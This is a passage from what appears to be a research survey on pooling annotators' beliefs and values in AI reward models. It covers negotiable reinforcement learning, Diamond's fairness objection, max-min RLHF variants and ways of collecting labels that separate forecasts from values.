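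Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier and longer version of the work, that the imaginary coin is strange. It links a claim about how the world works to a claim about what is worth pursuing, though neither principal need believe in this link. A red cake is evidence that Alice was right about the colour, but not that she should have the cake.

Under Dietrich's linear-geometric rule, new evidence changes the group's belief but not the weights on people's values. This separation means giving up full ex ante Pareto. In his version of the duel, both gentlemen initially want to fight, with expected utilities of 0.1 and 0.85, but the group values the duel at −0.74.

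### Standing by the result of the referendum

The pooled scores are inconsistent because they favour the referendum but rank both of its possible results below the compromise. Letting the weights shift removes this inconsistency. Without that shift, if the town asked the model for advice again after a Yes win, and the legislature could still restore the compromise, the model would recommend restoring it. If Ann and Ben had known this, they would have had no reason to prefer the referendum, because it would have led back to the compromise whichever side won.

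Under Critch and Russell's rule, a Yes win gives Ann 90% of the weight. The victory then scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 and the compromise scores 0, so the system keeps the result instead of choosing the compromise. It would do the same after a No win, with the roles reversed. This is an advantage over a model that follows each unanimous label separately.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) named the approach and used a small agent to observe its behaviour. The agent moved around a grid with two kinds of goal. The first principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that it would slip to a neighbouring square on 20% of moves.

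When moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2 and then, after eight successes in a row, turned towards goal 1. The second principal had given that run a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the first principal's relative weight had grown about sixfold. In the slippery version, the first move slipped, which the first principal had thought impossible, so their weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

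Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing principal's expected reward at each point, using 100 simulated continuations. The second principal's expected reward fell sharply once the agent turned away, and the first principal's collapsed as soon as that principal's weight reached zero. They note that a losing principal may be tempted to end the cooperation.

### The same problem with impatience

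Pitis found a parallel result for people, or competing aims within one person, that discount the future at different rates. Suppose someone values a day of play at 0.5 and a day of work at 0.3. The value of play halves with each day of delay, while the value of work falls by only 10%. The combined value is 3.00 for working forever, 3.20 for playing today and working from tomorrow, and 1.00 for playing forever. The best plan is to play for exactly one day and then work. But if the weights reset each morning, the same plan looks best again the next day, so the person plays forever.

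Pitis proves that when a group's members have different discount rates, a group ranking that ignores history cannot generally satisfy expected utility theory, Pareto indifference and dynamic consistency together. Dynamic consistency means that today's preferences about tomorrow's choices match tomorrow's preferences. The algebra closely resembles Mongin's. For each member i, the proof gives wᵢγᵢ = wᵢγ, where wᵢ is the member's weight, γᵢ is the member's discount factor and γ is the group's. Every member with a non-zero weight must therefore have the same discount factor.

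The solution is similar too. After each step, the agent multiplies each aim's weight by its discount factor. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while another day of play followed by work is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the person starts work. The agent has to store only one extra number for each aim.

Discounting tomorrow by half has the same effect on choices as believing there is a 50% chance that tomorrow won't come. When tomorrow comes, the impatient aim loses weight, just as a forecaster who had thought tomorrow unlikely to come would.

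### What a reward model would have to store

A standard reward model scores a response from the prompt and the response alone. To follow Critch and Russell's rule, it would also need the history h of what the system has observed, and would score response y by

Σᵢ wᵢ · Pᵢ(h) · Vᵢ(y | h)

where Vᵢ(y | h) is annotator i's expected utility from the response after updating on h. If nothing relevant has happened since the annotators gave their labels, this is just the weighted sum of their Vᵢ. The difference appears when a conversation continues after the user has acted on some advice, or when an agent works on a long task, or when a vote that was in the future during training has since taken place.

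The running weights take up only one number per annotator, but the predictions are harder to get. The developer needs each annotator's probability for whatever the system might observe, and the theorem gives no rule for annotators who never made a forecast. One reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the paper by Desai and colleagues, doubted that people could or would state their beliefs precisely enough. Another objected to the name "reinforcement learning", since the principals' models are given in advance. Critch lists learning the principals' beliefs and utilities among the open problems.

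### Bets that annotators never made

Alice and Bob choose the robot's policy knowing what it will do and what the other believes, but annotators make no such choice. Ann only marked one piece of advice as better than another. If Yes then lost the vote, a developer who followed the rule would reduce her influence on every later question, and she could fairly object that she had never agreed to risk that influence on the result.

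Critch replies that nobody has to assume the bets, because Pareto optimality requires them. If a bet would appeal to both principals, a policy that leaves it out is worse for each of them, judged by their own beliefs and values. Critch and Russell also hope that Pareto-optimal policies will make sharing an AI system more attractive. Two countries that can't agree on a policy for a shared system may each build their own and race, which leaves both with less time to make their systems safe.

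That argument is good for parties who can walk away, but it has little force for annotators, who own no part of the system and won't build a rival one if the developer declines to settle their bets. Even for owners it is incomplete, because Critch concedes that a policy which serves one principal and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal, so the principals still have to bargain over the starting weights. Critch and Russell add that the benefits depend on the principals upholding the contract after they know who has won. The NIPS reviewer who doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely also thought people would often prefer a fairer result to a Pareto-optimal one.

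### Losing influence through poor forecasts

The weights can change quickly. After three votes on which Ann said 90%, Ben said 10% and Ann's side won, her weight would be 9³ = 729 times his. Small differences in accuracy have the same effect more slowly. If events of some kind happen 60% of the time, and Ann always says 60% while Ben always says 50%, Ann's weight would typically be about 7.5 times Ben's after 100 events and more than 20,000 times his after 500.

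Mongin and Pivato mention two reasons for favouring good predictors. Good predictors probably prepared better for what happened, which may deserve a reward. People might also endorse these weights, because the probability they give to a state expresses how much that state matters to them. But poor predictors probably prepared badly and may need compensation, and many people think social ethics shouldn't depend on whose beliefs turned out to be correct, or lucky. Mongin and Pivato leave the question open.

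The case against letting weights depend on predictions seems stronger for annotators. They make no preparations for the events they forecast, so there is nothing to reward. If Ben was chosen to represent people who share his values, those people lose their influence because of his forecasts, which they may not share. A developer could limit this loss by keeping separate weights for separate subjects, but that would generally leave some attractive bets unsettled, so the policy would no longer be Pareto-optimal.

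Pitis's work suggests another compromise, historical discounting, in which each new weight is a mixture of the weight carried over from the past and a fresh starting weight. If the fresh part were 10% and Ann and Ben started with equal weights, Ben's share could never fall below 5%. Pitis proposed the method for time preferences, where the first decision-maker loses little by it. In an example where tastes change over ten days, the first day's planner still gets 3.105 out of a possible 3.200 when the fresh part is 10%. Applied to forecasts, historical discounting too would give up some ex ante Pareto improvements.

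### When the system knows more than its principals

The rule uses only the principals' beliefs, even if the agent has better information. Suppose the robot knows that red and green cakes are equally common. By its own estimate, the bet is worth 15 to each of Alice and Bob and the split is worth 20 to each, but it still makes the bet. Pitis criticises Desai and colleagues' construction for this reason, and concludes that developers should try to bring people's probabilities together.

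Mongin and Pivato accept that Theorem 1 is open to the objection from spurious unanimity, but say it avoids complementary ignorance. This seems too generous, because the group avoids the mistaken belief that the card is probably not the joker only by forming no belief about the card. Both people in that example want to bet on an ordinary card, so ex ante Pareto still makes the group place the losing bet.

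Defenders of the ex ante criterion can answer that a group which relies on its own belief has to decide what counts as a final outcome, and its choices may reverse when it describes those outcomes in more detail. Hild proves that any rule whose choices survive such refinements reduces to ex ante aggregation. Mongin and Pivato reply that this result favours the ex ante criterion when the ex post criterion is the only alternative, but may favour a compromise when one is available. Their Theorem 2 provides such a compromise, and it lets the group use better information.

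A simpler defence is that the robot should tell Alice and Bob what it knows before they settle on a policy. If both believe it, they will choose the split themselves. Critch suggests that principals might trade information for influence, with Alice giving up some of her weight in return for learning what Bob has seen.

### Disagreement that survives discussion

Critch and Russell assume that the principals know one another's beliefs and no longer wish to change their own, a situation they call a "persistent disagreement." They describe this assumption as critical. It also requires the principals to be honest about what they believe. The cake example shows that the rule does not encourage honesty, although one NIPS reviewer thought it would because accurate predictions earn more weight.

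Suppose Alice is 90% sure of red but reports 50%, while Bob reports his beliefs truthfully. If the cake is red, their weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.1, and Alice still gets all of it. If it is green, the ratio is 0.5 to 0.9. Splitting the cake then scores 28 and giving it all to Bob scores 27, so Alice gets half. By her real beliefs, she now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27, while Bob expects only 18. Critch lists incentives to misreport as an unsolved problem. An individual annotator may have little to gain from misreporting, but an organised group that wanted to influence a widely used model could gain a lot.

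Annotators who work alone don't meet the first part of the assumption either. Ann doesn't know that Ben gives Yes a 10% chance, or why. If a conversation lowered either person's confidence in the result they expect to below five sixths, that person would switch to the compromise, and there would be no unanimous preference for the referendum to respect.

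## Fair chances and fair results: Diamond's objection

Suppose Ann and Ben did talk and came to share every belief. The impossibility theorems would no longer apply to them, and by Harsanyi's theorem a developer could pool their values with one fixed weighted sum. A second conflict would remain, because a weighted sum ignores how equal people's chances and final results are. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967 with an example about tossing a coin.

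### One prize for two people

Ann and Ben both want a prize that only one of them can have. It is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and going without is worth 0. The group can give it to Ann outright or flip a fair coin to decide who gets it.

| | Ann's expected utility | Ben's expected utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets the prize | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A coin decides | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The two options tie with equal weights. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives Ben a "fair shake". The Pareto principles can't rank the two options, since Ann would rather have the prize outright and Ben would rather toss the coin. Diamond objected to the premise that the group must obey expected utility theory.

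Diamond's objection is to the independence axiom. An impartial group is indifferent between Ann having the prize and Ben having it. If each option is mixed half and half with "Ann has the prize", the first is unchanged and the second becomes a coin toss between Ann and Ben. By independence, mixing both options with the same lottery leaves the group indifferent, so it can't prefer the coin toss. Mongin and Pivato recall Machina's example of a mother who could give a present to either of her two children but would rather draw lots, a preference that expected utility theory can't account for.

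Giving up independence is not enough to justify preferring the coin. Mongin and Pivato point out that the tie also follows from *statewise dominance*, a much weaker principle on which an option is better if its result is better in every state. In the version for ties, two options are equally good if their results are equally good in every state. If the coin lands heads, Ann has the prize under both options. If it lands tails, Ann has it under one and Ben under the other, and an impartial group ranks those results equally. Anyone who prefers the coin must therefore hold that it is the better option even though its result is not better in either state.

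### Harsanyi's replies

Harsanyi answered in 1975 that someone who judges for society should meet the same standards of rationality as everyone else. Sen replied that this begs the question, because the example tests whether expected utility theory is the right standard.

Harsanyi's other answer was that a "great lottery of life", in which anyone might have turned out to be Ann or Ben, came before either option. Once we count that lottery, both options gave everyone the same chance of the prize, so the coin adds nothing. Mongin and Pivato cite a 2010 reply by Grant and others, who argue that lotteries over who one is need not obey the same axioms as lotteries over what one gets. This seems right, because Ben can still win a coin toss but can do nothing with the chance of having been Ann.

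### Equal chances or equal results

In Diamond's example, one view prefers one of the options and the other ranks them equally. Adler and Sanchirico give an example, reproduced by Mongin and Pivato, in which two kinds of egalitarian rank the options in opposite ways. A fixed arrangement gives Ann a utility of 3 and Ben 1, while a gamble uses a fair coin to decide which of them gets 4 and which gets 0. Egalitarians who care about *ex ante* equality compare expected utilities, so they favour the gamble, which gives each person 2 instead of 3 and 1. Those who care about *ex post* equality compare what people end up with, so they favour the arrangement, where the gap is 2 instead of 4. Adler and Sanchirico side with ex post equality, which generally justifies spending more on risks such as pandemics and terrorist attacks, where everyone faces a small chance of harm and a few people suffer very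 badly.

Concern for ex post equality can also override a unanimous preference. Suppose a group must choose between two gambles for Ann and Ben, each decided by a fair coin. In the first, the winner gets a utility of 81 and the loser gets 9. In the second, the winner gets 64 and the loser gets 25. Ann and Ben both prefer the first gamble, which gives each of them an expected utility of 45 rather than 44.5. A group that cares about equality might add up the square roots of their utilities, which gives 9 + 3 = 12 for the first gamble and 8 + 5 = 13 for the second, however the coin lands. It would then choose the second gamble, violating ex ante Pareto, even though nobody disagrees about any fact.

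### Keeping ex ante Pareto

Epstein and Segal (1992) side with Diamond. They keep ex ante Pareto and replace independence with a preference for randomising. If the group is indifferent between two options while some people prefer one and some the other, a lottery between the two must be better than either. They also assume that a 75:25 mixture of two tied options is as good as a 25:75 mixture. From these and some standard conditions, Mongin and Pivato report, it follows that the group's value is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. A simple case is

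W = V_Ann + V_Ben + V_Ann × V_Ben

which gives 1 if Ann gets the prize outright, 1.25 for a fair coin, and about 1.19 for a coin biased three to one, whichever person it favours.

Critics object that this makes the group inconsistent over time. After the coin lands heads, giving Ann the prize is worth 1 and tossing again is worth 1.25, so the group should toss again, and so on forever. Epstein and Segal reply that the group should calculate expected utilities at one relevant time and remember that Ben has had his chance.

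*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009, published in a journal in 2010) describes a worse problem. Suppose climate change will either help the extreme latitudes and hurt the low ones or do the reverse, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If every region now has a utility of 2, and the change would leave half of them with 4 and half with 0, each region still expects 2. Ex ante egalitarianism therefore counts the change as harmless, even though it ranks both possible outcomes as worse than the present one.

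### Keeping group rationality

Hammond and Broome keep expected utility for the group. Hammond defended it by appealing to consistency over time, which is closely linked to the expected utility axioms. Their approach still adds up people's utilities, but each person's utility already reflects the evaluator's concern for distribution.

Broome applies a similar idea to the coin. If it matters that Ben had a fair chance, then losing a fair toss is a better outcome for him than being passed over, and his utilities should reflect that. Suppose losing the toss is worth 0.1 to either Ben or Ann. The utilities then total 1.1 however the coin lands, against 1 for giving Ann the prize outright, and no axiom fails. But somebody has to decide how much a fair chance is worth, and the theory doesn't specify this. The abstract of *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* (2015) makes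 a similar criticism about priority for the worst-off, that the Hammond–Broome approach leaves unclear how to give it and how far doing so overrides people's preferences.

Fleurbaey tries to make this explicit. He asks for three things:

- If an option's result is better in every state, the option is better.
- If everyone is certain to end up equal to everyone else, the group follows their unanimous expected utilities.
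- If there is no risk, the group follows unanimous preferences.

Together with continuity, these imply that the group must convert each result into its *equally distributed equivalent*, the utility that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. The group then averages these numbers over the states. If inequality is measured using square roots, the equivalent of (4, 0) is ((2 + 0)/2)² = 1. The coin toss over who gets 4 and who gets 0 is therefore worth 1, and a certain 2 for each person is worth 2.

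The conversion matters when people share a risk. Suppose Ann and Ben can choose between a certain 2 each and a gamble with even odds that both get 5 or both get 0. Both prefer the gamble, and they end up equally well off either way. A group that averaged the sum of square roots over the possible outcomes would reject the gamble, which scores about 2.24 against 2.83 for the certain option. A group using Fleurbaey's rule would accept it, because the scores are then 2.5 and 2.

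The rule can also reject a gamble that benefits one person on average and harms no one else. Suppose Ben has 2 for certain and Ann can swap a certain 2 for an even chance of 4.2 or 0.2. With square roots, the rule rejects the swap because it is worth about 1.93 and the status quo is worth 2. It would accept the swap if Ann were alone, but with Ben there, either outcome creates inequality. Fleurbaey admits that this is awkward, since the people who face no risk include the dead, whose utilities would then affect decisions about the future. He also proves that a group that accepts every such swap and satisfies his dominance condition must return to a weighted sum of utilities.

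The rule doesn't favour Diamond's coin either. Fleurbaey assumes, with Broome, that the utilities already include any value in having had a fair chance.

### Why a single reward never favours the coin

Suppose response A serves one group of users, response B serves another, and no response serves both. Under a single pooled score, still the typical design according to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), a policy that gives A with probability p earns

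p · r(A) + (1 − p) · r(B)

which is never more than the larger of the two scores. If the scores are equal, every p earns the same. Like Harsanyi's observer, the developer's objective gives no reason to prefer the coin to always serving the first group.

The KL penalty does leave some randomness in the trained policy, but for a different reason. When A and B have equal scores, the best policy keeps the odds the model gave them before this stage. If the model gave A 99 times as often as B, the best policy will too.

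An objective can favour the coin only if it is non-linear in people's expected rewards, as Epstein and Segal's is. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point for a welfare function that gives extra weight to whoever has less. With such a function, randomised policies can reach fairer outcomes than any deterministic one.

### Two ways to help the worst-off group

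A popular alternative to one pooled score is to keep a separate reward r_g for each group g and maximise the reward of the worst-off group. This "max-min" idea has two versions, depending on whether the developer takes the average or the minimum first:

- minimum of expected rewards: min over g of E[r_g]
- expected minimum reward: E[min over g of r_g]

Suppose policy 1 chooses at random between two responses. One is worth 1 to group 1 and 0 to group 2, and the other is worth 0 to group 1 and 1 to group 2. Policy 2 always gives a compromise worth 0.4 to each group.

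| | Group 1 expects | Group 2 expects | Minimum of expected rewards | Expected minimum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 (coin) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Policy 2 (compromise) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Maximizing the minimum of expected rewards selects policy 1, while maximizing the expected minimum selects policy 2. Both groups prefer policy 1 and agree on the model's sampling probabilities, so the expected minimum violates ex ante Pareto even when beliefs are shared.

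Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use almost the same example but measure welfare by the geometric mean of users' rewards. They calculate this mean within each episode and then average across episodes, so that a policy that is unfair in every episode doesn't count as fair. They prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected geometric mean. An efficient method does exist, however, for the geometric mean of expected rewards.

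Fleurbaey gives the best argument for overriding both groups' preference for policy 1. Before the draw, everyone knows that policy 1 will leave one group with nothing, but not which group. If that group knew it would lose, it would prefer the compromise, policy 2. The groups' shared preference for policy 1 therefore depends on ignorance, and Fleurbaey thinks we should give more weight to the preferences people would have if they were informed. This is a reasonable argument for policy 2 when the loss is serious and happens once. It is much weaker when the draw is repeated every day with the same groups.

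Developers could also take a weighted average of the two versions, an approach that Mongin and Pivato trace through several papers. With half the weight on each, the compromise response scores 0.4, the coin scores 0.25, and always serving group 1 scores 0. This ranking fits both Diamond's intuition and the ex post egalitarian's. But Fleurbaey objects that such mixtures also combine the drawbacks of both approaches, and in this example the average still violates ex ante Pareto.

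### Which version the published methods use

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) maximises the lowest expected reward among groups of annotators. The method first sorts annotators into groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best explains their labels and refitting the models. At each training step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy toward that group's reward model. Because the expectation covers prompts as well as responses, a policy can also satisfy this objective without randomness, by favouring one group on some prompts and another on the rest.

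They first tested the max-min method on GPT-2, with film reviews. Four fifths of the simulated preferences favoured positive reviews and one fifth favoured short ones. Training on a single reward made the reviews positive but long, while the max-min method made them positive and short. In a larger test with a 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 simulated the annotators. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted only 42% of the minority's choices correctly, compared with 70% when the groups were equal in size. By the minority's standards, policies trained on such a reward model beat the original model 45–46% of the time on three datasets, and the max-min policies beat it 56–60% of the time. The majority also did slightly better under max-min. Part of the gain came from correcting the imbalance, since a single reward trained on equal numbers reached 52–54%.

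These experiments are good evidence that a single reward can neglect a minority. The GPT-2 test provides little evidence for choosing between the two versions of max-min, because they give different results only when no response serves everyone well, and a review can be both positive and short.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, combine the individual rewards for each response first and average afterwards. Their formula for N people is

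(1/α) · log[(1/N) · Σᵢ exp(α · rᵢ)]

At α = 0 the rule is defined as the ordinary average, and as α falls toward minus infinity it approaches the minimum, which gives the expected-minimum version. In the example above, it ranks the compromise above the coin once α is below about −0.82. But it still produces one score per response, and the developers average that score over the policy's responses. Tossing the coin and always serving group 1 are therefore equally good for any α, so this version of max-min protects people from unequal results but remains open to Diamond's objection.

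*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki 2026) also combines rewards response by response, but it gives more weight to groups that have done badly so far. When the two groups' weights are equal, its formula scores the coin at 0.28 and the compromise at 0.20, so in this example it ranks the coin higher, as the minimum of expected rewards does. *APPA* evens out how well the groups do over training and doesn't require each response to treat them equally.

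They compared APPA with plain averaging and with the expected minimum by training three small models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, to predict how people in different countries or American demographic groups answer survey questions. APPA improved the worst-off group's score by up to 28% over averaging. On the international questions, it also beat the expected minimum on both the average and the worst-off group's score for all three models. On the American questions, the smallest model had a higher average under the expected minimum than under APPA (0.823 against 0.780). An earlier comparison, *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), also found that adaptive weights gave the worst-off group better scores than averaging.

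The expected minimum may have done poorly partly because of how Srewa and colleagues measure success. Their score for the worst-off group is the lowest of the groups' *average* rewards, which is the ex ante measure, but the method they compare against trains on the ex post measure. They also report a fairness index, which measures how equal the groups' rewards are on each question. The coin would score 0.5 on both measures, while the compromise would score 0.4 for the worst-off group and a perfect 1 on the fairness index. A developer needs both numbers to see which kind of equality a method has achieved.

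### Sampling from several reward models

Another approach is to use several objectives instead of one. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) train a small, weighted ensemble of reward models. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for any two responses, the total weight of the reward models that prefer the first equals the share of annotators who prefer it. Developers then train a separate policy on each reward model. They can show users several answers, pick the policy that suits a particular user, or draw a policy at random according to the weights. If annotators split evenly between serving Ann and serving Ben, the random draw gives each an equal chance of being served, as Diamond's coin does.

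The method needs several labels for each pair but not the annotators' identities. It fits the first reward model to the observed vote shares and each later one to the remaining error, adjusting the weights as it goes. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, but that a small ensemble can come close. They show that the number of models needed to reach an average squared error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε.

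They trained ensembles of up to eight models on four datasets, three with human annotators and one with scores from other models. Their benchmark was a perfect single reward model that always picks the response most annotators prefer. On a pair that splits annotators 60:40, such a model has a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16. Ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than this benchmark on all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at around six models. The benchmark treats a reward model's output as all or nothing, but a Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 60:40 split. However, a policy that only maximises the Bradley–Terry model's score will give the response that 60% of annotators prefer every time.

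Calibration measures agreement with vote shares, and the experiments didn't test whether groups do better under the resulting policies. Sampling in proportion to the weights also differs from max-min. If 80% of annotators belong to group 1, a calibrated ensemble can serve group 1 in 80% of conversations, while maximizing the minimum of the groups' expected rewards would serve each group half the time.

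Sampling can even break ex ante Pareto. Suppose the compromise were worth 0.9 to each group instead of 0.4. An ensemble with one reward model per group and equal weights is perfectly calibrated, but each policy gives its own group's favourite response, so the compromise never appears. Both groups expect 0.5 and would prefer the compromise's certain 0.9. The developer can't detect this from the labels, because each group ranks its own favourite first and the compromise second whether the compromise is worth 0.4 or 0.9.

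The same labels fit a different ensemble. One of its reward models ranks the compromise first, group 1's favourite second and group 2's favourite last, and the other ranks them in reverse. Every pair still splits 50:50, but this ensemble gives the compromise half the time, although neither group ranks it first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge the general limitation that pairwise labels can't reveal how many people rank each response first. They also say that on highly contested questions a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring the population.

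### Taking turns

Much of the conflict between the two max-min objectives disappears when the same groups use a system repeatedly. Suppose each group's rewards add up over conversations, and the developer takes the expected minimum of the groups' average rewards over the whole series. The coin scores 0 for a single conversation, just over 0.4 after 16 independent tosses, which beats the compromise, and about 0.46 after 100.

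Taking turns does better still. If the system serves group 1 in one conversation and group 2 in the next, both groups average exactly 0.5 after every second conversation, regardless of luck. Fan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that buys dessert for a household whose members like different things. This week's choice should depend on who got their favourite last week, so the policy needs a record of the past. Their learning algorithm therefore keeps a running total of each user's rewards.

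A standard reward model keeps no such record, and a record would barely help someone who asks only one question. If a community consults a chatbot once about its referendum, a better answer for someone else later does not compensate that community, and the developer still has to choose between an equal chance and an equal result.

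## Collecting labels that keep facts and values apart

A developer has to know what each annotator expected to happen and what they wanted to happen before applying any of the narrower unanimity conditions or replacing annotators' forecasts with better ones. An ordinary comparison label records neither. Extra questions cost money, so it matters how often annotators' disagreements involve facts.

### Why annotators disagree

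Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed count in *Diverging Preferences*, using the individual labels from two public datasets. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten types. One pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%.

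| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

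Only the row on errors is clearly about facts, and only facts about the text, such as whether a calculation is right. No row covers disagreement about what would happen to somebody who followed the advice. Such disagreements may be rare in these datasets, whose prompts come mostly from ordinary chatbot use. But the researchers inferred the causes from the prompts and responses, which would not show an annotator's private forecast. They also looked only at pairs on which annotators disagreed, so their sample would have excluded a pair like the referendum and the compromise.

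Forecasts matter more in medicine. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented mental-health messages on eight scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Even so, their intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and anything under 0.40 counts as poor agreement. They disagreed more about replies that touched on suicide than about those on attention disorders.

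In interviews, the first psychiatrist said the main question was whether a reply could hurt someone. The second worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and never try again. The third gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply stated outright that it came from an AI and not a professional. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is about values and that better measurement won't resolve it. This seems only partly right, because the second psychiatrist's view includes a testable prediction about what cold replies do to people, and the first psychiatrist might change some ratings if it proved true.

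Experts agree more when they only have to describe a reply. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which covers emotional support, reports agreement between experts of 0.80 on whether a reply soothes and 0.69 on whether it helps the user see things differently. Lay raters' agreement was 0.27 and 0.26, though on a slightly different statistic. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a median agreement of 0.33 between crowd workers and experts, and the crowd workers rated replies as more empathic than the experts did. These gaps suggest that lay annotators miss things experts notice, but they don't show whether the two groups want different things for the user.

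*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) proposes a rough way to sort disagreements. A disagreement is noise if fixing mistakes or clarifying instructions removes it, and signal that developers should keep if it comes from annotators' personal beliefs and experiences. This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't separate Ann's forecast from her values, since both count as signal.

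Clearer instructions reduce disagreement. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), two annotators disagreed on about 8% of one model's outputs before there were written guidelines and about 3% afterwards. But guidelines can settle both what counts as harmful and what is true. One annotator, with an East Asian background, objected to a line about a man named Tanaka being too busy as a ninja to visit Lebanon. A North African annotator did not object. They may have differed in how much they cared about the stereotype, or only one may have recognised it.

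### How to measure spurious unanimity

No direct measurement of spurious unanimity in preference data has turned up, but Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, collected some of the data needed for one. They asked 20 people in Malaysia whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, and to give a brief written reason for each answer. Three people judged each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, two or three of the responses each had majority support, meaning that at least two of the three people accepted them. Chua and colleagues used the reasons to show that there can be sensible grounds for a response that loses a vote. Researchers could use the same kind of data to count how often people accept a response for contradictory reasons.

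A better test would vary people's forecasts. Researchers would start with advice whose results are uncertain and find pairs of responses that about ten annotators all label the same way. They would then ask the annotators to choose again, assuming randomly assigned odds. If Ann and Ben assume a 90% chance of a Yes win, Ann still picks the referendum and Ben switches to the compromise. At 10%, Ann switches and Ben doesn't. People who share both a forecast and a value would usually move in the same direction.

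The rate of spurious unanimity would be the share of unanimous pairs for which no single set of odds leads everyone to repeat their original choice. This applies the no-betting test to choices. Some annotators will change their answers for no particular reason, so a control group should label the same pairs twice without being told any odds. If none of 300 unanimous pairs were spurious, the true rate would probably be below 1%, and a developer could reasonably stop worrying about spurious unanimity for that kind of prompt.

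### Comparing results instead of responses

The simplest way to keep Ann's forecast out of her label is to ask her to compare results instead of advice. Ann and Ben would compare each possible victory, Yes or No, with the compromise. The developer fits a reward model to these labels and scores each response by averaging the scores of its possible results, weighted by the best available forecast. Each victory scores −0.54, as before, so the referendum scores −0.54 whatever the forecast. The compromise ranks higher, with a score of 0.

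This design satisfies ex post Pareto as long as the model can score each result separately. It violates ex ante Pareto because it uses one forecast and one score per result, so Ann and Ben don't get the referendum they both want.

Separating facts from values in the labels doesn't remove the distortion caused by scoring outcomes by win rates. With three annotators like Ann for every one like Ben, a Yes victory scores 0.20 and a No victory −1.46. At a 90% chance of a Yes victory, the referendum scores 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 1.46 = 0.03 and narrowly beats the compromise, even though its average utility is −0.8. To avoid this, the developer can ask about gambles with stated odds, such as a five-in-six chance of a Yes victory, and keep each person's answers separate. Ann's answers then show how much worse she finds a No victory than the compromise.

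Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a related idea on a chatbot that advises shoppers who can't see all the product details. Normally an evaluator judges the conversation as soon as it ends. In their version, a language model first simulates what the shopper buys and whether it meets their needs, and the evaluator sees this before judging. The simulation does not depend on how the chatbot described the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by making the purchase sound better than it is.

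A language model was the evaluator in training, but 200 people tried the finished chatbots. They rated the ordinary one 3.74 out of 5 before learning whether the product met their requirements, and 2.65 afterwards. The other chatbot's rating barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71. The regret rate was 64% with the ordinary chatbot and 23% with the other.

This is good evidence that people's ratings of advice depend on forecasts that can be badly wrong. It is weaker evidence about panels that disagree, because the experiment gave each shopper a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and whether the product met it was a plain fact.

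The main drawback is that somebody has to describe the results. If the description is just "Yes wins", Ann has to guess whether the victory will last, so her label again depends on her forecasts. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that advice with effects over many stages will need more elaborate simulation.

### Asking for forecasts and values separately

A developer can also ask each annotator how likely each result is and how good it would be. Annotators could score their best result 100 and their worst 0, and place the others in between according to the gambles they would accept.

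| | Chance of a Yes win | Yes victory | Compromise | No victory | Referendum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 100 | 83 | 0 | 90 |
| Ben | 10% | 0 | 83 | 100 | 90 |
| Group, using averages | 50% | 50 | 83 | 50 | 50 |

Ann and Ben each value the referendum at 90 and the compromise at 83, which matches their labels. Averaging their forecasts and values first gives the referendum 50, so the group keeps the compromise. The developer can also see that their agreement fails the no-betting test.

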